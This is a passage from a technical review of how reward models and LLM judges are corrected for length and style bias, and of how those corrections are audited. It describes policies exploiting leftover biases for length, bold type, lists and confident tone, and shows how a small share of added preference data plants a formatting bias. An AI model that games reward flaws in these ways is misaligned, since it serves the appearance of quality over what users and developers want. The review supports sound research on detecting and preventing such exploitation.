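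The fitted curve removed almost the whole gap for GRM but overcorrected FsfairX, which then did 20 points better when the good answer was the plain one. ALBM and the information-theoretic method at its chosen strength both left gaps of more than 40 points. The methods can't be ranked from this table because the reward models and training data differ between the two studies. But the results show that the preference for style can disappear or reverse while overall accuracy stays almost the same.

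Shinoda and colleagues also repeated the DPO experiment in which Huang and colleagues had found that the fitted curve did better than the penalty in all four pairings of chat model and reward model. They used the same two chat models, and FsfairX was again one of the two reward models. This time the penalty had the higher length-controlled win rate in all four pairings.

| Chat model and reward model | No correction | Length penalty | Fitted curve | Neuron method |
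|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 37.5% | 44.5% | 39.8% | 41.9% |
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.8% | 44.0% | 43.1% | 39.5% |
| Gemma, GRM | 58.8% | 61.5% | 59.9% | 59.2% |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.3% | 61.0% | 60.6% | 57.8% |

The penalty led by less than one point with FsfairX. Its lead was larger with GRM, but there it also corrected far more strongly for length. The longer answer was preferred in 55% of GRM's training pairs without correction, 53% with the fitted curve and only 26% with the penalty. The fitted curve had a higher raw win rate than the penalty in three of the four pairings, and each method had the higher MT-Bench score in two. Which correction ranks higher therefore depends on the metric as well as the experiment.

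### No consistent ordering

The table lists the direct comparisons between pairs of methods, including earlier ones. The results for CoLD are accuracies, those for Li and colleagues are benchmark averages after PPO, and the rest are mostly win rates of policies or selected answers.

| Comparison | Results |
|---|---|
| Product of experts against length penalty | Better in one of three cases (*CoLD*); better in both (Li and colleagues) |
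| ALBM against length penalty | Worse in all three (*CoLD*); better in both (Li and colleagues) |
| ODIN against length penalty | Better (Chen and colleagues); better in all four (*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*) |
| Fitted curve against length penalty | Better in all four (Huang and colleagues); worse in all three (*CoLD*); worse in all four (Shinoda and colleagues) |
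| Product of experts or ALBM against fitted curve | Better in all three (*CoLD*) |

ODIN's lead over a fixed penalty is the only result that more than one study found and none contradicted. In the second study, the lead ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points. The joint methods beat the fitted curve in only one experiment, by one team, on maths steps. In that experiment, the curve made the selected solutions longer in two of the three cases.

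Who ran an experiment predicts its result better than the type of correction does. CoLD, the information-theoretic method and the rewritten pairs each came first in their designers' main comparisons. The neuron method is a partial exception, because its designers report higher length-controlled win rates for the simple penalty than for their own method.

Correlation with length would not show which approach is better either. Lamparth and colleagues found that post-hoc calibration can reduce the pooled correlation while raising the correlation within prompts. A fairer test would use the same preference data and tuning effort for a fitted curve and a joint method such as ODIN, then compare the resulting policies at equal answer lengths. None of these studies included such a test.

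## What happens when a policy is trained on the corrected reward

A developer fits or trains a length correction on one set of answers, then optimises a policy that writes different ones. The policy moves towards answers with high corrected rewards, including those whose rewards are too high. A correction that looks complete in an audit can therefore leave a bias that the policy can exploit, or remove a bonus that had been leading the policy to better answers.

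### Why a correction may not carry over

Suppose a reward model gives no bonus for length up to 300 words and one point for every 100 words beyond that. If the calibration answers are all between 100 and 300 words long, the fitted curve is flat and the correction subtracts nothing. A policy can then gain two points by padding its answers to 500 words.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the bonus is one point per 100 words up to 300 words and then stops growing. A line fitted to the same calibration answers would keep subtracting a point per 100 words beyond that length, where there is no further bonus to remove. The policy would then lose reward for useful detail. (Both examples are invented, but the curve fitted for FiMi-RM did flatten like this, at about 100 tokens.)

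A policy's answers can change a lot during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of difficult chat prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A length-correction curve fitted to the original answers would have had little data at the new lengths.

Lamparth and colleagues approximate a reward as a weighted sum of features such as length, tone and formatting. The weight on length depends on both the reward model and the answers used to fit the sum. Subtracting the length term makes that weight zero on the audit distribution by construction, so measuring it there again mostly confirms that the subtraction worked. On the policy's own answers, the weight on length may not be zero, and the weights on other features may have changed too.

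DPO provides an example, because the policy itself implies a reward. Park and colleagues (2024) found that this implied reward was only weakly correlated with length on preference data like the training set, but substantially correlated with it on the trained policy's own answers. Adding a length penalty to the loss made the answers shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implied reward on the policy's answers in 11 of 12 penalised settings.

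### Correction, substitution and overcorrection

The features that a reward model favours are often correlated, so removing one bias can change how strongly a policy exploits another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To detect it, they compare a policy optimised against the original reward with one optimised against the corrected reward, using the same KL coefficient for both. The outcome depends on the change in true reward, the quality that the developer wants, and on whether the average level of any other unwanted feature changes.

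| True reward | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No practical effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Their first theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. The theorem applies to ranking accuracy, the correlation between length and reward, and any combination of such measures, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the audit.

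The proof uses an example with three features, which we can call length, confident tone and quality. In the audit set, the features are uncorrelated, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds all three, although only quality matters. The correction then removes length. The audit results are the same whichever policy the developer trains next.

The outcome depends on how the features are correlated in the starting policy's answers. Removing the length bonus changes the optimised policy's average tone and average quality by −1/β times each one's correlation with length. The table shows four starting policies.

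| Correlation of length with tone | Correlation of length with quality | Change in tone | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

Removing the length bonus lowers answer quality if the policy's longer answers tend to be better, since the bonus had been raising quality by accident, and improves it if they tend to be worse.

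Substitution here means any change in another unwanted feature, so the third row qualifies even though the policy's tone becomes less confident. If the correlation between length and tone were −0.5, confidence would rise by the same amount, which is closer to the usual meaning of the word. The theorem also holds in that case.

The proof also relies on the audit answers having a different distribution from the starting policy's answers. If the audit uses the starting policy's answers, an auditor who knows β can weight each answer in proportion to exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy would write. This estimate is unreliable if the optimised policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

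Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. If a correction halves every difference, accuracy stays the same, but the effect on the policy is the same as doubling β.

Audits can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who optimised policies against ten reward models and used the other reward models to measure how well each policy did. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and its policy's results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore partly predicted how well a policy did, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

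The second theorem is that measuring the true reward and the other unwanted features on both optimised policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions in the first table. In practice, the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the corrected reward's flaws, and a list of features to check. The developer would miss a shift to a feature that isn't on the list, or a change that leaves a feature's average the same.

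### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Lamparth and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' fitted curve by using it to select answers. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths questions. The researchers fitted the curve on some of the prompts, then used each of five reward models to choose the best answer to each remaining prompt, with and without the correction. They used the method's standard settings rather than tuning them for each reward model.

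On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But the average within-prompt correlation, which is the relevant one for best-of-N, rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows length-controlled win rates for the answers chosen after the correction against those chosen before it, so a result above 50% is an improvement.

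| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | Within-prompt correlation after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |

The correction worked as intended for DeBERTa, the only one of the five reward models with a strong bias towards long answers. After the correction, the four newer models all favoured shorter answers to the same prompt. Two reward models chose significantly better answers after the correction and two chose significantly worse ones, but all the win rates were within two percentage points of 50%.

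On GSM8K, the average within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096, but DeBERTa improved greatly while the other four became much worse.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | Within-prompt correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.015 | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | 65.8% | 66.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | 71.9% | 71.3% |
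| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | 68.3% | 68.3% |

For the four newer models, the average absolute correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.12, and this time the models favoured longer answers. Average accuracy across all five fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 points.

Differences between prompts could explain why the direction changed. On AlpacaEval, prompts that call for long answers may also get higher scores, so the correction would lower the scores of long answers too much. On maths questions, prompts that call for long answers may get lower scores, as may have happened in *CoLD*, so subtracting the curve would raise the scores of long answers. If this is right, fitting the curve to differences from each prompt's average would fix much of the problem, but the experiment did not test this.

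The experiment is therefore limited evidence about optimisation. The same model wrote the calibration and test answers, so the policy did not change, and the failure came from the pooled fit. Training a policy would also shift the answers, adding to that problem.

The researchers also tested Fein and colleagues' method of removing a length direction from the hidden states, and it did better. It brought the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero for all five reward models and won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four of them. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the win rate was only 46.2%, worse than with the fitted curve. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this is another experiment in which the designers' own method performed better.

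### A length penalty in GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO. They started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained four policies for 600 steps at each setting, each with a different random seed.

In the confidence test, each policy answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions and stated the probability that each answer was correct. The AUC measures how well these probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

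| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The larger penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policies became less accurate on open-ended factual questions and slightly more confident. Training without a penalty caused neither change, so the penalty must be responsible. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy with the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With the smaller penalty, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to detect clearly with four seeds.

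Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as harmful substitution. Expressing doubt takes extra words, and earlier research found that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty further rewards dropping caveats. But the researchers didn't test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change, and confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. The penalty may have harmed factual answers in some other way, which would make this overcorrection. Either way, a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have missed the damage.

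The experiment tested neither a fitted curve nor a bias expert. The reward model had little length bias to remove, and it already gave padded answers lower scores in Fein and colleagues' maths test. A fitted curve would probably have subtracted less. The experiment used only one starting policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Other work suggests that the side effect depends on the setting. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters using PPO with a length penalty. GPT-4's preference for the policies still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was too many cautious refusals, which is almost the opposite of overconfidence. However, Miao and colleagues did not compare these refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

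A length correction might also affect agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other readers considered at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. Penalising length could therefore favour endorsement. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often a policy changed its answer when the user objected.

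### Formatting is easy to exploit

Bold type and lists can raise a reward without adding much length, so a length correction does little to discourage them. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured the preference for formatted answers with 200 pairs of answers for each kind of formatting. The answers in each pair differed only in whether they had the formatting. An unbiased reward model would choose the formatted answer 50% of the time.

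| Reward model | Chose bold type | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% |

OffsetBias-RM and ArmoRM both have some protection against length bias. OffsetBias-RM, a fine-tuned version of FsfairX, has a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists. ArmoRM almost always chose the answer with bold type, despite its verbosity correction.

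A very small amount of data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues took about 72,000 preference pairs, removed those that contained the formatting under study, and added pairs in which the formatted answer won. When the added pairs amounted to 0.7% of the original data, the resulting reward model chose the answer with bold type 88% of the time, up from 57.5%. For lists, the same proportion raised the figure from 51% to 77.5%.

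They then trained policies against a reward model biased towards both bold type and lists. In offline DPO, the starting policy wrote all the answers before training. In iterative DPO, they split the same number of prompts into three rounds, and the updated policy wrote new answers for each round.

After one round with 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with 60,000. Later rounds increased formatting further, and PPO also produced more of it than offline DPO. A policy seems to exploit a bias more when it keeps writing new answers and having them scored. Huang and colleagues' experiment with the fitted curve used only one round of DPO, so it was a relatively mild test.

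Zhang and colleagues also adapted ODIN's two heads to formatting, replacing the number of tokens with a count of bold words or list items. Bold type was so rare that many training batches contained none, which made the correlation loss unstable. They therefore grouped pairs with the formatting together and skipped the loss in batches without any. Correcting for both kinds of formatting reduced the preference for bold type from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. The researchers used corrected reward models to rank existing chat models but did not train a policy on one, so it is unclear whether the correction would still work during policy training.

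### Does joint training avoid the problem?

The theorems compare policies before and after a correction, so the developer needs the same measurements whether they subtracted a curve or trained a second component. In the three-feature example, a quality head that had learned tone plus quality would give the same reward as subtracting length and lead to the same four outcomes.

The correction in a jointly trained reward can also weaken on unfamiliar answers. ODIN's and ALBM's scores were nearly uncorrelated with length on the training data, but part of the correlation returned on other datasets. The main expert doesn't change while the policy trains, so the policy can exploit any remaining preference for length.

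Joint training may leave the policy fewer other biases to exploit, because the bias expert in Shen and colleagues' method isn't restricted to length and might also absorb a preference for lists or a confident tone. But it can absorb quality in the same way, and Shen and colleagues did not test which other features it had learned.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found none with enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded. Five had at least one result in which true reward fell. Twelve others reported better policies but measured too few of the other features that might have changed. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward.

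The product of experts and ODIN, both among the twelve, produced better policies in their designers' tests, but neither team measured other biases in those policies. For the product of experts, Shen and colleagues also reported no uncertainty estimates and took the prompts for their comparisons from a single source. For ODIN, Chen and colleagues used only one starting model and compared each policy with that model, not directly with a policy trained on the uncorrected reward. The published results for both methods are therefore consistent with a successful correction, a contaminated success or a harmful substitution.

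The survey does not show that joint training is safer than post-hoc adjustment. It lists the methods of Huang and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues among the five with a failure only because of the best-of-64 experiment, and Lamparth and colleagues did not run that experiment on any jointly trained reward model.

### Updating the correction as the policy changes

A fitted curve is much easier to update than a bias expert. During reinforcement learning, the reward model already scores each new answer, so the developer can refit the curve to those scores in seconds, without new labels. GRPO also produces several answers to each prompt, so the developer could subtract each prompt's average before fitting, which would avoid the problem with pooled curves.

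Updating a bias expert means retraining the reward model, normally with new preference labels for the policy's latest answers. ODIN might need fewer new labels, because its correlation loss uses only scores and lengths. A developer could apply that loss to the policy's new answers while continuing to train the ranking loss on the old preference pairs, but Chen and colleagues did not try this.

Refitting also has risks. Each new curve changes the reward that the policy is being trained to maximize. If the policy's answers become similar in length, they provide little information about how the reward model scores other lengths, so the developer would need to keep some older answers in the calibration data. Refitting also removes any real advantage that the policy's longer answers have gained. Finally, the policy's own answers determine the curve and could distort it, as the truncated answers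 did in AlpacaEval, although training does not directly reward this while the curve is fixed within a round.

None of the experiments described here compares a curve refitted each round with one fitted only once, so the main practical advantage of post-hoc adjustment remains untested. Some evidence suggests that fixed corrections become less effective. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) selected the length penalty that shortened answers most in the first round of training and kept it for four rounds. Overall, the penalty reduced length only slightly and made performance worse. The paper did not test adjusting the penalty in later rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have helped.

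*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes a similar problem with AI judges used as a reward. Correcting the judges' length bias before training often didn't prevent it during training, so the developers monitored whether answers were getting longer without getting better, and recalibrated the judge as soon as they saw this. This resembles refitting, but it changes the judge itself and doesn't test whether updating a fitted curve would be enough.

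In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the researchers collected preferences on the optimised policy's answers after each round, added them to the earlier data, trained a new reward model and restarted reinforcement learning from the initial policy. The unwanted behaviour grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but by then the policy's win rate was also improving more slowly, because the bias and quality were strongly correlated. The experiment used an ordinary reward model, so it doesn't show how a bias expert would perform.

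Another approach is to limit how much reward the policy can gain from the remaining bias. *Unlocking the Critic* fitted its length correction once, to 512 responses, and the policy exploited the length bias that remained. The paper then gave a reward of 1 to every response whose corrected score was above a threshold and 0 to the rest. Once a response passed the threshold, changing its length to raise the score further did not increase its reward, and the policy stopped exploiting the length bias.

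The resulting policy matched one trained with correctness labels. This approach suits mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong and the researchers could set the threshold using known results. Answers to open-ended questions have no natural cutoff, and a single threshold would discard most of the information about which of two good answers is better.

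## What an auditor can check in each approach

Post-hoc adjustment corrects the reward with a fitted curve, so an auditor can see what the correction removed, undo it, and re-estimate it on new data more easily than with joint training. The curve doesn't make it any easier to show that the corrected score still measures quality, because an auditor can know exactly how many points the developer subtracted without knowing whether those points were bias.

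| Test | Fitted curve | Bias expert |
|---|---|---|
| See what the correction removed | Compare raw and adjusted scores | Save the bias expert, and train an uncorrected reward model for comparison |
| Undo the correction | Add the correction back | Use the uncorrected reward model |
| Estimate it again on new data | Refit to new scores, without labels | Retrain, normally with new preference labels |
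| Show that quality survived | Needs separate evidence of quality | Needs the same evidence |

### Seeing and undoing the correction

With a fitted curve, the developer can publish the raw score, the correction and the adjusted score for every answer. An auditor who thinks the correction is too strong can add back some or all of it, such as the 0.9 points taken off the long answer's lead in the bread example. If the fit is a straight line, the developer can publish its slope. Locally weighted regression has no single set of coefficients, so the developer would have to publish the curve's height at each length, or the calibration data and the smoothing settings.

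A jointly trained reward model has no raw score, but the developer can save the bias expert instead of discarding it, run it on the audit answers and measure how closely its scores follow length. If length explains only part of the variation in those scores, the rest could come from other shortcuts or from quality. Comparing pairs of correct and incorrect answers of equal length would help to tell which. If the bias expert usually scores the correct answer higher, its scores probably partly reflect quality. Shen and colleagues' bias expert also read noisy input, so its score for an answer can change between runs, and an auditor would need the random seeds or an average over many runs.

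Adding the bias expert's score back doesn't recover an ordinary reward model, because each expert affected what the other learned. Suppose the main expert scores the short answer 0.3 higher and the bias expert scores the long one 0.9 higher. Their combined score is 0.6 higher for the long answer, but a reward model trained alone on the same pairs might have scored it 0.4 or 0.8 higher. To measure the effect of joint training, an auditor needs a reward model trained from the same starting point, with the same data and settings but no bias expert. Training runs differ by chance, so several such models would be better than one.

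Some joint methods give an auditor more to check. FiMi-RM first trains an ordinary reward model, and a saved copy from that stage could serve as an approximate uncorrected baseline, though it would have had only about half the training steps. CoLD keeps its bias estimator and subtracts the estimated bias, so an auditor can see that part of the correction for every step of a solution. ODIN's length head is easy to save, but adding its score back would not undo the training, because ODIN's losses also changed the features that both heads use.

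Edits to a finished reward model are as easy to undo as a fitted curve. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method that changes only the final linear layer's weights, and tests it on five public reward models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. An auditor who has the old and new weights can calculate how much the edit changed each answer's score, and can restore the old weights. An auditor can do the same with the direction that Fein and colleagues remove and the neurons that Shinoda and colleagues fix at their median values. These corrections are harder to interpret than a curve, because a change in weights doesn't by itself show which part of an answer caused the change in score.

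### Estimating the correction again

An auditor can refit a curve in seconds, but refitting it to the answers it will correct makes the result look better than it is. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, use cross-fitting to avoid this. They divide the answers into five groups and correct each group with a regression fitted to the other four.

They also keep all answers to one question in the same group. On ASNQ, a set of questions with candidate answer sentences, the remaining correlation between the adjusted score and an index of surface features was 0.139 with this grouping. When answers to one question could fall into different groups, it was 0.047, just inside their limit of 0.05.

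Refitting the correction 20 times with different groupings changed the main results on each dataset by only a few thousandths. An auditor can easily check this kind of stability for a fitted curve, but checking it for a bias expert takes much more compute because every repetition is a full training run. The check covers only answers like those in the data, and Weon and Kang's experiment with computer code shows how easily a correction can fail on others.

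### A test with known correct answers

The experiment used 353 short Python problems from MBPP, a standard set in which each problem comes with tests that a correct program must pass. For each problem, the researchers prepared four programs:

- a correct one without comments
- the same program with explanatory comments and a docstring, a description placed inside the function
- a buggy one without comments, made by a small change such as replacing a plus sign with a minus
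- the same buggy program with comments and a docstring

All the programs were tested to confirm which were correct. Comments don't affect what a program does, so if the score is supposed to measure correctness, any change in it from adding comments is an effect of style.

The reward model was a smaller version of the DeBERTa model in Fein and colleagues' tests. The correction regressed its scores on nine style features, including character count, comment count and whether the program had a docstring.

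| Comparison within each problem | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of comments on a correct program's score | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Effect of comments on a buggy program's score | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Lead of correct over buggy, both without comments | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Lead of correct over buggy, both with comments | +0.087 | +0.084 |
| Correct without comments beats buggy with comments | 50.7% | 58.6% |
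| Correct with comments beats buggy without comments | 61.5% | 55.0% |

The correction clearly reduced the effect of comments. Neither remaining effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the 95% intervals are wide (−0.110 to +0.031 for correct programs), so Weon and Kang describe the effect as reduced rather than removed.

Subtraction hardly changed how far correct programs scored above buggy ones, but the test's design made this almost inevitable. Correct and buggy programs had comments equally often, and the two programs had identical style features in 341 of the 353 pairs, so both got nearly the same correction. The result therefore doesn't show that subtraction would preserve quality when better answers also tend to have a different style.

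In the first version of the test, the researchers' software reformatted the buggy programs but not the correct ones, so style features alone could partly distinguish them, with an AUC of 0.638. Reformatting all the programs in the same way fixed this.

The test does not depend on how the developer made the correction, so an auditor could give the same programs to a jointly trained main expert and its uncorrected counterpart. However, Weon and Kang tested only post-hoc corrections.

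### Correcting for length alone

The researchers then added programs with a single comment line and compared several corrections. The table shows how much each kind of added text changed the score.

| Correction | One comment, correct program | Docstring and comments, correct program | One comment, buggy program | Docstring and comments, buggy program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.227 | +0.083 | −0.199 | +0.154 |
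| Straight line in length | −0.170 | +0.620 | −0.141 | +0.682 |
| Curve that can only rise with length | −0.226 | +0.084 | −0.198 | +0.151 |
| Flexible curve (spline) | −0.079 | +0.477 | −0.049 | +0.541 |
| Boosted decision trees on length | −0.128 | +0.334 | −0.084 | +0.415 |
| Nine style features | −0.018 | −0.035 | +0.018 | +0.035 |

The reward model penalised a single comment and rewarded a docstring, so no correction based only on length could describe its behaviour. The fitted straight line sloped downwards, and subtracting it raised the scores of longer programs, including those the reward model already favoured for their docstrings. Weon and Kang see the slope as a compromise between these opposite reactions. Differences between problems may also have contributed, because the line was fitted to all problems together, as in the essay-and-trivia example.

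They did not test Huang and colleagues' locally weighted regression, but its flexibility probably would not have helped, since the other flexible curves also made the docstring effect several times larger. An auditor could plot any of these curves and see exactly what it subtracted, but would find the error only by testing programs with different kinds of comments.

The correction for nine features failed in a similar way on new commenting styles. The researchers fitted it to the original programs and applied it unchanged to programs in three other styles. The table shows the effect of the added text on correct programs.

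| Added text | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| A docstring and comments in a different layout | −0.159 | +0.195 |
| A comment at the end of each statement, no docstring | −1.150 | −0.185 |
| A docstring at the top of the file and blank lines, no comments | −0.340 | −0.695 |

The correction worked fairly well for comments at the end of each statement, but it reversed the effect of the different layout and doubled the effect of the docstring at the top of the file. Adding the different layout to the fitting data worsened the results for the other two styles (−0.578 and −1.024). The style features only partly distinguished the layouts, and the reward model's scores depended on differences that the features did not measure.

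The direction of the bias also depends on the reward model. The larger DeBERTa model penalised comments, lowering a correct program's score by 0.335. A newly fitted correction reduced the penalty to 0.055. An auditor therefore can't assume that a correction developed for one reward model will suit another, even one from the same family.

### Better on a subset, worse overall

Most audits lack pairs with known correctness and controlled changes in style. Weon and Kang studied that situation with datasets of questions and candidate answers. In their main experiment, a small relevance model scored 8,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. They counted a sentence as correct if it contained the answer, and they fixed the whole analysis before the model produced any scores.

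They first trained a simple predictor to find the correct sentences from only four surface features: sentence length, question length, the difference between the two, and how much their words overlap. The sentences it got wrong formed a subset on which surface features are misleading. They then fitted a regression to predict the relevance score from these four features and the sentence's own words, and subtracted its prediction from the score.

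| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels on the subset (AUC) | 0.706 | 0.882 |
| Agreement on all sentences (AUC) | 0.932 | 0.836 |
| Agreement on sentences that the simple predictor marked as correct (AUC) | 0.912 | 0.812 |
| Ranking of sentences within a question (mean reciprocal rank) | 0.876 | 0.824 |

The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The researchers calculated it only for questions with at least one sentence in the subset, and the ranking still got worse.

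The gain on the subset is repeatable. It was 0.176 with the original labels and 0.155 with labels from different annotators, and two other datasets also showed a gain on the subset and a loss overall. But the subset favours subtraction from the start, because it contains only sentences on which surface features point the wrong way. Weon and Kang showed this in a simulation where the score depended only on quality and surface features were merely correlated with quality. Subtracting the surface part still raised agreement on the subset from 0.903 to 0.987, while overall agreement fell from 0.973 to 0.748.

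A developer also can't restrict the correction to the subset, because finding its members requires the labels. A classifier that flags likely members for human review is more practical. Of the fifth of SQuAD sentences that the classifier flagged most strongly, 42% belonged to the subset, compared with 18% of all sentences.

These results show why an auditor who receives a result for hard or adversarial examples should also ask for the result on all examples. The results come from small relevance models, however, so they don't show that subtracting a length curve from a chat reward will lower its overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues' curve raised accuracy on RewardBench for most of the reward models they tested.

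### Why more judge verdicts don't help

For an AI judge, collecting more comparisons might seem to be a way to separate quality from bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that it can't be, if each comparison is between two fixed answers that each have their own quality. They write the log-odds that the judge prefers answer a to answer b as

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ,

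where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Lowering c by 1 and raising the quality of every elaborate answer by 1 leaves every probability the same. The verdicts therefore can't determine c, just as preference pairs can't determine how two experts should divide the effect of length.

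In practice, software still gives a value for c because the researcher assumes that quality is unrelated to elaboration, which makes one value more likely than the others. Xu and colleagues checked 48 sets of real verdicts and found that changing c never made the fit worse once the qualities could adjust, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Chatbot Arena's regression avoids this exact problem because it estimates one strength for each model, and each model writes answers of many lengths. However, the regression's length coefficient can still include some of the effect of real quality.

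The proof no longer applies if the judge sees the same content in two versions, one terse and one elaborate, and the regression assigns both the same quality. The difference between the two verdicts then measures c directly. With 40 pieces of content in two versions each, changing c by up to 1 in either direction changed the log-likelihood by 172.7; previously, it had made no difference. Weon and Kang's programs with and without comments serve the same purpose for scores of single answers.

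When an auditor can't produce such pairs, a few trusted comparisons can help them decide whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never approved a correction in 6,000 trials where elaboration reflected real quality. Those trials came from only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 6%. The rule also often rejected the correction where elaboration was pure bias, approving it in 34% of trials with ten comparisons and 59% with 40.

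The decision matters because the same correction can help or harm. On answers built so that elaboration was unrelated to quality, five judges with a strong bias found more of the best five answers after the correction, with the share rising by 0.20 to 0.32. On SummEval, a set of summaries whose length correlates with human ratings, the share fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

The choice of estimation method made less difference. The share was 0.85 whether the researchers estimated quality and bias together or subtracted a length effect afterwards, compared with 0.61 without correction. Neither method trains a judge, so this comparison does not test joint training. Both methods rely on the same assumption about quality, which an auditor would have to check.

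### Weak dependence in newer judges

A linear correction has little to remove from some newer judges' scores. Weon and Kang asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to score answer sentences from WikiQA, another question-answering dataset. Surface features predicted 3% of the variation in its scores, compared with 31% and 36% for two older relevance models. On the Python programs, style features predicted none of the variation in the scores of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. These are four tests of three models from one company, and Weon and Kang don't draw conclusions about newer judges in general.

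To show what happens when style and correctness go together, they then changed the sample so that every correct program had comments and every buggy one had none. The judges, the programs and their scores stayed the same.

| Judge | Variation predicted by style, balanced sample | Variation predicted by style, changed sample | Correct program wins before correction | Correct program wins after correction |
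|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 31% | 82.0% | 50.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0% | 52% | 93.8% | 60.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0% | 71% | 97.9% | 70.5% |

The last three columns are all for the changed sample. The judges were responding to correctness, but style predicted correctness in that sample, so the regression treated much of their skill as bias. The balanced sample showed no bias to correct, but an auditor who looked only at the changed sample would have seen a strong link between style and score and might have approved a correction that reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy to chance.

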